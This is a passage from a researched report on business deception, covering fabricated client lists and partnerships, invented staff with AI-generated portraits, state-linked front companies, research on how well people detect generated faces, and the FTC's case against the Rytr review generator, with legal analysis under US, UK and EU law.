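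Kalder, a New York start-up that helped brands run reward programmes, is the best established of these cases because its founder, Gökçe Güven, pleaded guilty. She began raising money in April 2024 with a pitch deck that listed 26 brands "using Kalder" and 53 more in "live freemium", meaning they used a basic version for free. *Startup CEO Charged With Fraud*, the January 2026 announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleged that some of these brands had only short pilot schemes, typically at a heavy discount, and that others had no agreement with Kalder.

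The deck also falsely claimed recurring revenue of $1.2 million a year. Güven kept an accurate set of accounts, which an outside firm prepared, and sent investors a second set with inflated figures. The May announcement, *Kalder CEO Pleads Guilty To Securities Fraud*, adds that she sent them a forged contract with a supposed brand partner. More than a dozen investors put in about $7 million.

Güven admitted one count of securities fraud and agreed to forfeit nearly $7 million. Prosecutors had also accused her of using false endorsements to get a visa for people of extraordinary ability. Her application allegedly included letters of support that she had digitally signed in business executives' names without their knowledge. She received the visa in the autumn of 2025, shortly before her arrest in November, so the immigration authorities seem to have missed the forgeries too. Her guilty plea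 did not cover the visa charge. Neither announcement mentions AI or who first doubted the client list.

Reports of her sentence conflict. On 2 November 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish fintech founder sentenced to 25 months in US prison for fraud* cited a Justice Department statement for the prison term and an order to repay $6.7 million. The next day, *Türk girişimci Gökçe Güven'e ABD'de karar* (2026), on a Turkish news site, reported that the court had converted the 25 months into two years of supervised release. US judges often order supervised release to follow a prison term, so the second report may have misunderstood a sentence that included both. Hürriyet's claim that prosecutors sought up to 52 years is doubtful, because that is the sum of the maximum terms for the four original charges. According to the Turkish site, prosecutors asked for three and a half years.

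The SEC has also brought a civil suit over Kalder, according to Crowdfund Insider. In another New York case, prosecutors charged Michael Brackett, the founder of the AI start-up Centricity, with fraud. He allegedly won a $500,000 investment by sending a falsified customer list with grossly inflated revenue figures, according to *Founder Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up Charged With Fraud*.

### Click Profit's famous partners

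Click Profit sold people online shops that it promised to build and run for them on Amazon and similar sites. In March 2025 the FTC (2025) alleged that buyers had paid tens of thousands of dollars because of false claims about earnings, AI and links with famous brands. PPC Land's *FTC settles with e-commerce scheme operators in massive fraud case* lists Nike, Disney, 3M, Colgate, Dove and Yeti among the brands.

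In its sales pitch, Click Profit claimed that the partnerships let it buy well-known goods in bulk at a discount. According to Entrepreneur's *‘Passive Income’ Amazon AI ‘Scheme’ Allegedly Scammed Customers*, the FTC alleged that the company had no affiliation with the brands and that its shops sold generic goods such as paper clips and food storage bags. Amazon had at some point blocked, suspended or closed about 95 percent of the shops, which stayed open for an average of 6.7 months.

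The FTC alleged that Click Profit lied about its use of advanced AI, among other things. The company advertised a bot that had supposedly taken sixteen developers more than three years and nearly $5 million to build. The FTC also alleged that the company threatened customers and used illegal contract terms to suppress honest bad reviews, which would have kept earlier buyers from warning later ones.

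A federal court temporarily halted Click Profit's business. According to the FTC's *Click Profit LLC*, the company and its owners agreed in August 2025 to a proposed settlement that would permanently ban them from the industry. The allegations therefore never went to trial.

### Why so few people ask

The LobbyMatic emails show that contacting a few organisations can be enough to expose a false client list. Six of the twelve organisations denied being clients. If they had given a customer the same answers they gave a reporter, a customer who wrote to two of them at random would have had a 77 percent chance of receiving at least one denial, and one who wrote to three would have had a 91 percent chance.

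An established company that adds false names to a real client list, as TechCrunch accused 11x of doing, is much less likely to be caught than one that makes up the whole list. If one of twenty listed clients is false, a buyer who emails three at random has only a 15 percent chance of contacting the false one.

Customers probably get fewer answers than reporters do. A press office has a reason to correct a journalist who is about to publish, but little reason to help a small firm choose its software. Silence is also hard to interpret. Toyota did not answer 404 Media, yet Politico reported that LobbyMatic had signed Toyota as a client. An honest denial can also be wrong, because a large company may not know that one of its departments is using a trial account.

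Incentives help explain why false client lists go unchecked. A customer who emails twelve listed clients does all the work, while every later customer benefits. Asking the seller for references is easier, but the seller picks who gives them. An investor has far more at stake and could demand to speak to customers. But founders can object that calls from strangers would annoy new clients, and an investor competing to get into a funding round may not insist. The organisations on the list could expose the lie most easily, but they usually don't know they are on it.

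US law makes some sellers' claims about their customers easier to check. The FTC's Business Opportunity Rule, one of the rules the agency accused Click Profit of breaking, requires sellers of many money-making schemes to give prospective buyers the names and telephone numbers of previous buyers at least seven days before a sale. A seller with many previous buyers may list only the ten nearest to the prospective buyer. Companies selling sales software have no similar duty.

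### Which laws cover a false logo

| Law | Does it cover a false client logo? | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews Rule | Probably not, unless an invented quotation or person comes with it | FTC |
| Impersonation Rule | Yes for a claimed partnership, arguably for a claimed customer | FTC |
| Section 5 | Yes, if it would mislead a reasonable buyer about something important | FTC |
| US trademark law | Yes, if people would infer approval or a connection | The owner of the logo |
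| US false advertising law | Yes | A competitor that loses business |
| US securities fraud law | Yes, if it deliberately or recklessly misled investors | The SEC, prosecutors and investors |
| UK rules on marketing to businesses | Yes, if it is likely to affect a firm's decisions | Trading standards officers and the competition regulator |

The definitions in the Reviews Rule fit a client's logo badly. A "consumer review" must appear on a site or platform that collects evaluations, and a company's own client list is not one. The closest match is a "consumer testimonial", an advertising message that people are likely to believe reflects the opinion or experience of a consumer who has used the product. The rule's examples include depictions of an individual's name, signature or likeness.

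The definition of an endorsement in the FTC's Endorsement Guides closely matches the wording of the Reviews Rule, but its examples include the name or seal of an organisation, which the Rule leaves out. A company accused over a logo would argue that the FTC left the phrase out on purpose. The FTC could answer that the examples are not exhaustive and that a logo under the heading "Our customers" reports a customer's experience, but it would also have to persuade a court that a corporation is a "consumer". The company seems to have the better argument.

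A seller that adds praise from a made-up head of sales to a company's logo has created a testimonial from a person who does not exist, which the rule bans. The testimonials Raz allegedly invented were aimed at investors, and the Joonko case became public before the rule existed.

### Partnership, custom and endorsement

The Impersonation Rule, in force since April 2024, is a better fit. It prohibits posing as a business and also misrepresenting "affiliation with, including endorsement or sponsorship by" a business. The misrepresentation must be material, meaning likely to affect someone's choice or conduct. When the FTC announced the final rule, its examples of what it could now pursue included using business logos in messages to consumers.

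A false claim to be a partner of Nike is plainly a claim of affiliation, and the FTC used the rule against Click Profit. That case settled, so no court has decided how far the rule extends. A false claim that ZoomInfo is a customer is harder to classify, because people do not usually describe customers as affiliated with the companies they buy from. The FTC would have to argue that a logo wall implies endorsement, as its own Guides suggest it can. A defendant could reply that buying a product is not the same as approving of it, but that reply would be weaker because companies put customer logos on their home pages so that visitors will assume approval.

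Sukkar's explanation about poor processes would matter when penalties are considered. The text of the Impersonation Rule does not require the business to have known that its claim was false, but penalties depend on the same test of knowledge as under the Reviews Rule. A company that forgot to remove a former customer might escape a penalty, while one that ignored a letter from the logo's owner would find it harder.

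A false client list or partnership claim can violate Section 5 of the FTC Act however it is classified, because the section covers any false statement that would mislead a reasonable buyer on an important point. The FTC has long applied it to sellers who deceive small businesses. A first violation usually brings no penalty, but a company can be penalized if the FTC has already sent it formal notice that the practice is unlawful. In 2021 the FTC sent more than 700 companies such notices about endorsements, and the practices listed included falsely claiming a third party's endorsement.

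### The firm that owns the logo

ZoomInfo could object without a regulator because the Lanham Act, the main US trademark law, lets a firm sue over a use of its name or mark that is likely to confuse people about its connection with, or approval of, another business. Courts allow people to use a trademark to refer to its owner, so a seller can usually name a real customer in a truthful sentence, but this does not protect a seller who invents the customer. Courts are also less tolerant when the use goes beyond what is needed to identify the owner or suggests an endorsement, and a row of full-colour logos can do both.

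Few of these disputes are worth a lawsuit. The logo's owner can seldom show that a small image on a stranger's website cost it sales, so it can realistically expect no more than an order to take the logo down. A stern letter often gets the logo removed without a lawsuit, though by then it may have helped to close a year's worth of deals.

A business that bought a product because of a false client logo cannot sue under the Lanham Act. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act's ban on false advertising protects commercial interests in sales and reputation, and it excluded businesses misled by a supplier into buying an inferior product. A competitor that lost the sale could have a claim. The buyer has to rely on contract, ordinary fraud or state law, and has often signed a clause saying it did not rely on anything outside the contract.

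### Why investors fare better

Shares in a private start-up are securities, so the main US ban on securities fraud applies to a pitch deck sent to a dozen venture capitalists. The SEC must prove a false statement about something that would matter to a reasonable investor, in connection with the sale of a security, and that the speaker meant to deceive or was extremely reckless. Unlike the SEC, investors who sue must also prove that they believed the statement and lost money.

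A false client list can easily meet the test for securities fraud. Investors use client lists to judge whether anyone wants the product, and a founder who keeps two sets of books will struggle to claim an honest mistake. Prosecutors can add wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years, when the pitch deck is sent by email. 11x's position is less clear, because a logo wall aimed at buyers may never have influenced an investor, and sloppy record-keeping does not amount to intent. Investor fraud also gets more enforcement resources. The New York prosecutors who charged Güven and Brackett have a securities fraud task force, while a firm that paid for three months of disappointing software has no comparable office to turn to.

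### Businesses as buyers in Britain and the EU

The UK's list of banned practices includes falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved or endorsed a trader, but it protects only consumers. The Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008, which remain in force, protect business buyers. They prohibit advertising that is likely to deceive the traders it reaches and so affect their economic behaviour, or harm a competitor. An enforcer must therefore show the likely effect of a false logo in each case. Offenders face a fine or up to two years in prison, but have a defence if they can show that they took reasonable precautions.

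The Advertising Standards Authority offers a quicker route. Its code counts anyone likely to see an advert as a consumer, including people at work. The authority could ask a company for evidence that its clients exist, as it asked Henry's Boots for evidence of a workshop, and uphold the complaint if the company provided none.

A British firm that signed a contract because of a false client list can also sue under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, without having to prove dishonesty. If it shows that the false statement helped persuade it to sign, the seller must pay damages unless the seller can prove it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Poor record-keeping would be a bad defence, because a company that does not keep track of its customers has few grounds for believing its own list.

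EU law also distinguishes between consumers and businesses. Its 2006 directive on misleading advertising protects traders through a general test like the British one and has no list of banned practices, though member states may go further. People who bought a European version of a Click Profit shop might count as traders and so get less protection. In *Benincasa v Dentalkit* (1997), the EU's highest court held that a man who had signed a franchise contract to start a business was not a consumer. The case decided only which country's courts could hear the dispute, but a seller of ready-made businesses would cite it.

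## Invented staff at real firms and at fictitious ones

A company wrongly listed as a client can deny it, but there is no real person to dispute an invented employee's listing, and outsiders seldom have a reason to ask whether a firm's head of marketing exists. Some firms that do real work have invented staff to look larger than they are. According to investigators, people working for China and North Korea have invented staff to make fictitious firms look real.

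### Small firms with large teams

In 2022 the journalist Evan Ratliff found AI-generated portraits on the "About us" pages of several companies. One was takeIELTS, an Austrian firm that prepared people for an English-language exam. Ratliff noticed that one employee wore a single earring and that another had shaved one side of his face more closely than the other, according to Hogg and Ratliff's *That company's 'About Us' page may be full of fake pictures*.

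Lukas, who ran the firm, confirmed that several of the staff pictures were fake. He thought they made takeIELTS look like "a big company working with professionals". The firm already seemed to have plenty of good reviews from genuine customers when he added the invented colleagues. When Ratliff checked some months later, Lukas had removed the pictures and changed the company's name.

Ratliff guessed that most of the firms had the same motive, and that some also wanted to appear more diverse than they were. Generated faces covered the website of Informa Systems, which reportedly sold training materials to the police in Austin, Texas. Only one employee, Mark Connolly, appeared to be real. Ratliff found the face of the supposed chief marketing officer, "Roger Tendul", on 30 other sites, and a dating website used it too, according to PetaPixel's *Companies Are Faking 'Staff' Portraits of People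 Who Don't Exist*. Neither account includes a reply from Informa Systems.

Tendul was easy to trace because the same face appeared on other websites, as with the founders of Mabel & Daisy. When a face appears nowhere else, a sceptic has to check whether the person exists.

### The marketing lead at Coots & Boots

The Financial Times did this in 2026 with Emilia Carrière, who was listed on the website of Coots & Boots, a British insolvency and restructuring firm, as its head of marketing and communications. Her profile, which appeared alongside those of the senior leadership, credited her with "calm professionalism and sharp editorial instinct" and gave her hobbies as golf, tennis, art and fine wine, as Sim reports in *Are You There, Boss?*.

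Roush (2026), in *The company PR person who doesn't exist*, quotes from the newspaper's article. Its reporter, Laith Al-Khalaf, phoned the firm's reception and learned that nobody named Carrière worked there. He also emailed asking to speak to her and got no answer. Carrière had supposedly spent more than a decade in public relations, but he could find no LinkedIn profile or any other trace of her online. A detection tool estimated a 97 percent chance that her portrait was computer-generated.

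Duncan Coutts, a director, told the newspaper that the firm had "expanded rapidly since incorporation" and that its investment in technology had supported its growth. He did not say whether Carrière existed. Her page then disappeared from the website.

The 97 percent figure is the least useful evidence here. A 2026 study, *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, describes current detection tools as not accurate enough to tell real content from fake. The phone call is better evidence, although a receptionist might not know the name of an outside consultant. Coots & Boots could have settled the matter by introducing her. It has not admitted inventing her, nor has it said in the published reports that she is real.

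### Fifteen publicists at Movchan Agency

In July 2026 a publicist named June Barton emailed Maggie Harrison Dupré, the Futurism reporter who had investigated Medvi. Barton wanted coverage for RiseGuide, a self-improvement app, and wrote again when she got no answer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* that Barton's profile picture, viewed at full size, had the watermark of a website that offers generated faces for download. The web address of Barton's supposed employer, VectorGuideHQ, redirected to Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm.

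The agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, confirmed that 15 of the names it used in emails to reporters were invented, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026). She blamed the damaged reputation of her email domain, which services such as Gmail consider when deciding whether to deliver a message. She bought "pre-warmed" domains, which a vendor had already used enough to build up a record, and these came with mailboxes that had names and pictures. She called the arrangement temporary, admitted that it fell below her standards and promised that it would not happen again.

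This might explain where June Barton's face came from, but not why the agency's staff kept writing to journalists under her name. The dates are also a problem, because Movchan said the trouble began "a few months ago", but freelance journalist Ellen Chang found dozens of the agency's pitches in her inbox, including one from October 2025. It claimed she had asked to meet a founder in Los Angeles during a conference in Las Vegas, according to Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026).

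The founder of RiseGuide and a representative of Joi AI, which sells AI-generated romantic partners, said they had not known about the fake publicists and objected to them. Dimitri Masin, chief executive of another client, Gradient Labs, told Tech.eu that he was disappointed but thought the practice was common. He estimated that 70 percent of the unsolicited emails he receives come from fake identities.

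Some of the invented publicists' pitches led to articles, reportedly including one about Joi AI in the New York Post. Because the articles are genuine, a client could truthfully display the newspaper's logo. Other companies have offered journalists invented experts. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, identified one as the "expert in residence" of a website selling art materials. Press Gazette also reported that Grace Carter of UKWritings, who very probably does not exist, offered Stylist magazine a first-person account of living with a fear of germs. Anyone who searched a newspaper's archive for these people would find them.

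Publishers can also deceive their own readers with invented staff. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, reported that a company called Brown Brothers bought the website Space Daily and then credited the site's articles to a NASA engineer it had invented.

### Thirteen consultancies looking for officials

On 10 June 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had seized 13 domains from suspected Chinese agents. Most of the websites posed as consulting firms, with names such as Centrik Global Consulting and Pulse Wave Global, and two used the names of peace foundations. The suspects had allegedly been creating the sites since November 2023.

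The scheme began with advertisements on hiring platforms such as Upwork and Wellfound for jobs like "Senior Analyst" and "International Affairs Consultant". The advertisements sought current or former US government and military employees to advise unnamed clients on subjects that interested the Chinese government. Applicants could earn relatively large sums for research reports. Recruiters then pressed them for "exclusive" or "insider" information, according to the FBI's sworn statement to the court.

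The same statement lists AI-generated photographs among the methods, along with aliases, fictitious people and the stolen identities of real people. The payments came through online accounts in invented names and, in some cases, cryptocurrency. The conspirators deny that any foreign government was involved. The Justice Department named no suspects in its announcement, and the judge who approved the seizures did not have to decide whether the allegations were true.

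### BlockNovas

BlockNovas presented itself as a cryptocurrency consulting firm and offered jobs to software developers. According to the security company Silent Push, it was one of three fronts that North Korean hackers used to attack the applicants. The Hacker News' *North Korean Hackers Spread Malware* (2025) quotes Silent Push's finding that BlockNovas claimed 14 staff, many of whom appeared to be fake. On an archived copy of its "About Us" page, BlockNovas also claimed more than 12 years in business, 11 more than its official registration supported.

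The operators obtained the faces in several ways. According to Hackread's *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Crypto Firms in Job Malware Scam*, the photograph of the chief technology officer, Gabriel Lima, was AI-generated, while that of the recruiter, Alexander Nolan, showed a real person with no connection to the firm. In CryptoSlate's *North Korean hackers used fake crypto firms to deliver malware*, a Silent Push analyst says that in another case the operators seem to have altered a real person's photograph with an AI tool.

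BlockNovas was a registered American company, but the South Carolina address it gave appears on Google Maps as an empty lot. Reuters reporters could not find the people named in its registration papers (*North Korean cyber spies created U.S. firms to dupe crypto developers*, 2025). Silent Push confirmed several victims. In April 2025 the FBI seized the firm's domain and posted a notice blaming "North Korean Cyber Actors" for fake job postings there. North Korea's mission to the United Nations did not immediately respond to Reuters.

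A false company history is often easier to disprove than a false face. In 2022 a supposed Boston law firm, Arthur Davidson, had what looked like generated lawyers on its "About Us" page and claimed to have won multi-million-dollar cases. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the firm's web address had been unused from 2005 until that year, and a news search found nothing about the firm.

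### What the staff page did for the deception

Job applicants can use a staff page to check that the person who contacted them works at the company. An applicant who heard from Alexander Nolan could look for his name on the company's website or on LinkedIn, where the operators had also set up accounts. The two sources would seem to support each other, but the operators wrote both.

Fourteen is also a convenient number because a firm of that size might plausibly need another engineer, and an applicant would not be surprised never to have heard of it. Applicants expect to answer questions about their own past, but many would hesitate to ask a possible employer for proof that the chief technology officer exists, and with a staff page to look at they did not have to ask.

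An official who would refuse money from a Chinese intelligence officer might accept it from a consulting firm, because many former officials earn a living by writing reports for private clients. The fake consultancies and their invented staff gave the payments an innocent explanation. The conspirators also used contracts and confidentiality agreements, which made the firms look more legitimate and may have discouraged recruits from asking a colleague's opinion.

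A web search will confirm a stolen name and career, but the real person may notice and complain. A generated face avoids that risk because it belongs to nobody, but it has no career attached to it. A persona that combines a real person's name with a generated or altered portrait gets some of the benefits of both.

An invented employer can also make an invented employee more believable. When the news organisation The Markup (2026) advertised a job, several applicants it suspected were fake said they had worked for PixelFyre Code Labs. The firm seemed to exist only on LinkedIn, and its web address led nowhere.

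### Can people tell?

In the best-known experiment on generated faces, from 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found that people could tell them from photographs only about half the time, no better than chance, and rated them slightly more trustworthy. Farid told NPR, in *That smiling LinkedIn profile face might be a computer-generated fake*, that the faces might seem more trustworthy because the software produces average features, which look familiar. According to the review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), later work found that viewers took White generated faces for human more often than real ones, and that the people who made the most mistakes were also the most confident.

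Those results are dated. The faces came from generative adversarial networks, an older technique in which one program learns to make images that another program cannot tell from real ones. Image generators and the public's experience with their output have both changed since then.

Two more recent experiments found very different accuracy rates. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 54 percent on portraits. Participants needed more than ten seconds, on average, to do meaningfully better than guessing. They were probably more familiar with AI than the general public. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026 and found an average accuracy of 85.2 percent.

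Part of the gap comes from the choice of pictures. Kim and Kim used portraits from two 2025 systems, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and many participants said they had relied on a painting-like appearance or odd texture. Two-thirds of the pictures in their pool were generated, so answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67 percent. Accuracy also fell with age, by 0.6 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers, so a 60-year-old on a phone would score about 18 points below a 30-year-old on a phone.

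A rough calculation for a page like BlockNovas's assumes that viewers are equally good at recognising real and generated faces. At 54 percent accuracy, a viewer would call seven or eight of 14 generated faces fake, but would also call six or seven of 14 real ones fake, so the two pages would look almost the same. At 85 percent, the figures would be about 12 and two, and the invented team would stand out. However, participants in these experiments knew that some of the faces were generated, while visitors to a staff page usually don't and may not think to check.

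Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that 283 people with exceptional skill at recognising faces were better at spotting AI-generated faces than 381 ordinary participants. Few buyers or job applicants are that skilled at recognising faces.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, an October 2026 study by Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, asked 27 image generators for pictures of people without mentioning looks. In the study, 550 American adults rated the attractiveness of a sample of these pictures and of photographs on a seven-point scale. The photographs averaged 3.10, and faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated pictures averaged between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher. A firm that generates pictures of its staff will therefore tend to get attractive faces even if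 it doesn't request them.

The same researchers ran a simulated hiring exercise in which 570 people assessed applicants for a customer service job. Some saw applicants with AI-generated faces, chosen because people had rated them highly attractive, while others saw retouched or unretouched photographs of real people. Everyone also assessed the same set of real applicants. Participants who had seen the generated faces considered these real applicants less trustworthy and less employable, and put fewer of them forward for interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. If staff pages work in the same way, an honest firm with ordinary photographs could seem less trustworthy because of its rivals' invented employees. However, the exercise did not ask participants to decide whether to trust a company.

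### LinkedIn's rules and removals

LinkedIn requires every profile to represent a real person and bans profile pictures that don't show the user. In December 2021 Renée DiResta, a researcher at Stanford University, received a sales message there from Keenan Ramsey, who supposedly worked for the software company RingCentral and whose profile picture showed only one earring. DiResta and her colleague Josh Goldstein then found 1,003 accounts with generated faces, which together listed at least 63 employers. Their study, *This salesperson does not exist*, describes how they followed LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" feature from one fake to the next, looked through companies' "People" lists, and searched for marketing firms that advertised AI-enabled sales leads. The software of the time placed the eyes in the same position in every picture, which made the fakes easier to recognise.

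These accounts sent an opening sales message, and a real employee took over if the recipient replied. Sixty of them claimed to work for RingCentral, which said that none ever had and blamed an outside marketing firm that it would not name. One supplier rented out "AI-generated avatars" for $300 a month. The chief executive of another supplier, airSales, told NPR that its contractors made profiles at their own discretion and that he knew of no specific rule against avatars.

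LinkedIn removed most of the profiles, along with the pages of two marketing firms, after the researchers reported them. It had already removed more than 15 million fake accounts in the first half of 2021, and said it caught the vast majority at sign-up. The 1,003 profiles were few by comparison, but they had passed those checks and contacted real people.

Companies whose names appeared on such profiles had to work harder to get them removed. Krebs on Security (2022) reported in October that LinkedIn had at first told the firm ISOutsource that profiles of its non-existent employees did not break the rules. After a third complaint, LinkedIn asked for a spreadsheet of the firm's actual employees, and the fake profiles soon disappeared. DiResta and Goldstein had suggested a simpler arrangement, in which LinkedIn would notify a company whenever a new account named it as an employer. This would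 protect real firms such as RingCentral, but a fictitious one such as BlockNovas would have confirmed that Gabriel Lima worked there.

The rule also applies to workers openly presented as AI. In January 2025, LinkedIn removed at least two accounts for AI "co-workers" that advertised themselves as open to work, according to 404 Media. LinkedIn later deleted 27 pages with a combined 5.9 million followers, and Indicator credits its own articles on spammy job listings with prompting the deletions.

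Giving an invented employee a LinkedIn profile breaks the site's rules and may attract a complaint, but the lack of a profile was among the things that made the Financial Times doubt Emilia Carrière.

### The law when nobody bought anything

A false staff page can break Section 5 in the United States, or consumer law in Britain and the EU, if it would affect a customer's decision. British and EU rules specifically cover misleading claims about a trader's identity and qualifications. An invented tutor at takeIELTS would probably affect that decision, because customers pay for teaching. An invented head of marketing is a harder case, because an insolvency firm's clients would have little reason to care who writes its press releases. None of the reports on takeIELTS, Coots & Boots or Movchan Agency mentions a regulator.

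The journalists Movchan Agency deceived had bought nothing from it. Its clients might have a claim if their contracts promised pitches from real publicists, but otherwise the matter is mostly one of professional ethics. PRSA, a US trade body for public relations, responded by urging agencies to set clear rules for using AI and disclosing its use.

Job seekers don't buy anything either, so British consumer law, which mainly concerns decisions about buying products, fits a fake vacancy badly. The FTC can treat a false job offer as a deceptive practice under Section 5. Its Impersonation Rule covers somebody who poses as a real employer, but BlockNovas was invented and didn't impersonate another business.

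Using a fake persona can be a crime even if nobody buys anything. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 covers anyone who dishonestly makes a false statement in order to gain or to cause a loss, and US prosecutors can use laws on wire fraud and hacking. Identity theft is a narrower charge, which fits the consultancies' alleged theft of real people's details but not the invention of an employee whose name and face are both made up. According to Reuters, a company that North Korea controls may not operate in the United States. Under sanctions law, the authorities in the BlockNovas case would therefore not need to show that Gabriel Lima had fooled anybody.

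The consultancies paid the officials they recruited, whereas consumer law assumes a victim who has lost money. Here the victim is the government, and a recruit who hands over secrets may be an offender. The Justice Department's list of suspected crimes therefore begins with bribery and also includes identity theft and money laundering. An American who knowingly passes classified information to an unauthorised person can be guilty even if he believed the client was a private firm.

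Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence for a person to help a foreign intelligence service in its UK-related activities if they knew, or reasonably ought to have known, that their conduct might do so. A recruit could cite a convincing staff page to argue that they had no reason to suspect this.

### Why the government seized the domains

Like the people behind the ghost stores, operators in China or North Korea were unlikely to pay a fine or obey an order to stop. A domain seizure is an action against property, so the government doesn't have to find the owner first. An investigator sets out the evidence in a sworn statement, and a judge can issue a warrant on probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial.

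The choice of web addresses also helped. All 13 consultancy domains ended in .com or .org, and organisations based in Virginia maintain the central registers for both, so a US warrant can take over such an address wherever the website is hosted. The FBI replaced the consultancies' pages with warnings, which may reach people who had already applied and return to the sites.

But seizing a domain leaves its operators free to start again under another name, as ghost-store operators do. The alleged scheme had been running for two and a half years before the government acted. An owner can contest a seizure in court, but only by coming forward, so the evidence behind it may never be challenged.

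The Justice Department has tried to extend its reach in its North Korean cases by pursuing people in the United States who help the schemes, since it can arrest them. It has no equivalent programme against ghost stores that use invented widows and shopkeepers. Prosecutors could in principle seek to seize such a shop's domain, but they would have to show fraud even though the seller had usually sent something. By contrast, FBI counter-intelligence staff and national security prosecutors paid attention to the consultancies.

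## Rytr and generated web pages: who answers for the tool

In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant, of breaking the law because one of its features wrote customer reviews on request. Rytr published no reviews itself, whereas the sellers, affiliates and agencies in the earlier cases were accused of putting fakes in front of the public. Fifteen months later the FTC, under new leadership, decided that it had never had a valid case against Rytr.

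### What the review generator produced

Rytr offered 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts and story plots, and in April 2021 it added one called "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's complaint, a subscriber chose a language, a level of creativity and a tone such as "convincing" or "worried", then typed a few words into two boxes. The software returned up to three versions of the text. A subscription cost $9 a month for 100,000 characters, or $29 for unlimited text.

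In one session a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the software returned a review by a supposed owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. When someone entered "this roofing contractor" and "roof damage repair", it wrote as a grateful homeowner who praised the firm for handling the insurance paperwork. Another request about a roofing company returned a review by a supposed customer who was "a roofer by trade" and had used the company for over two years. Readers tend to take this sort of detail as a sign that something really happened. The reviews that "Lance Smith" posted for invented electricians lacked it.

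The FTC alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated over 10,000 reviews, 114 over 1,000, and 630 over 100. Even if these groups overlap, that makes at least 380,000 reviews. One subscriber generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or about 1,260 a day. On the $29 plan, each of those reviews would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. A third generated hundreds for garage-door repair companies in 13 places, including Seattle and Beverly Hills, and a fourth signed up with a business email address and generated thousands for a business of the same name.

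These totals overstate the number of reviews anyone could have used, because one request could return three versions of the same review. The FTC did not identify any generated review that had appeared online.

### The two charges

Rytr itself had told shoppers nothing, so the FTC relied on a doctrine called means and instrumentalities, under which a company that supplies others with the tools to deceive the public itself violates Section 5 of the FTC Act. The doctrine goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.* (1922), about a company that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops buying from it knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court held it responsible because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers. The FTC later used the doctrine against makers of punchboards, gambling devices that shops used to sell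 goods by illegal lottery.

The FTC alleged that Rytr's review generator was similar because it had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use", where "de minimis" means negligible.

The FTC's other charge against Rytr was unfairness, which does not require a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the injury outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC argued that fake reviews waste buyers' money and take sales from honest firms, that readers cannot recognise them, and that nobody benefits from an unlimited supply of them.

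The FTC's three Democratic commissioners voted for the complaint against Rytr, and the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Rytr had already withdrawn its review-writing feature and agreed to settle. The order barred it from offering any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials, or promoted for that purpose. Rytr could keep selling the rest of its writing assistant, even though the software could still write a review. The FTC approved the final order in December 2024, with the same two commissioners dissenting.

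### Whether a draft can be a fake

Two consumer groups supported the order during the public comment period. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that misleading reviews were overwhelmingly the most likely use of the feature. Truth in Advertising (2024) pointed out that users did not have to enter anything about their experience of the product. This is a good argument, because a tool designed for honest reviewers would start by asking about that experience. Honest reviewers also need only one review of each product.

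The two dissenting commissioners saw the output as a draft. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a customer who corrects an inaccurate first draft before posting it has deceived nobody. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, added that even the wrong details could be useful. A dog owner who reads an invented line about reduced shedding might remember that the dog had shed more, and say so in the review. She also asked why Rytr would offer three versions to compare if it expected people to post them blindly, though three versions would be just as convenient for someone who wanted many different fakes.

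Ferguson compared the generator to pencils, word processors and billboards, all of which can carry a false advert. He also cited *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), in which the Supreme Court allowed Sony to sell video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses, although people could copy films with them. He warned that the FTC's theory would let the government ban Microsoft Word because somebody might type a fake review in it, which would threaten free speech. The comparison is weak because Word, unlike Rytr, does not supply the details of a review. Holyoak answered that subscribers chose the tone, decided whether the review was favourable, and could edit it before deciding whether to post it, so the statements were theirs and not Rytr's.

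Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use. Much of the dispute was therefore about how people used it, which the FTC had not established. Holyoak noted that the FTC did not say how long the 630 subscribers had taken to generate their reviews. A hundred reviews in three years might be harmless. In *The Growing AI Conundrum Fake Reviews Edition*, Truth in Advertising said the dissenters' points were worth considering but did not accept them as reasons against the case.

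The dissenters were more persuasive about the tool as a whole than about its heaviest users. One customer could not have written 83,000 reviews of movers from experience. An innocent explanation is possible, such as a researcher who wanted examples to train a fake-review detector, but the user was much more likely a reputation agency or a seller.

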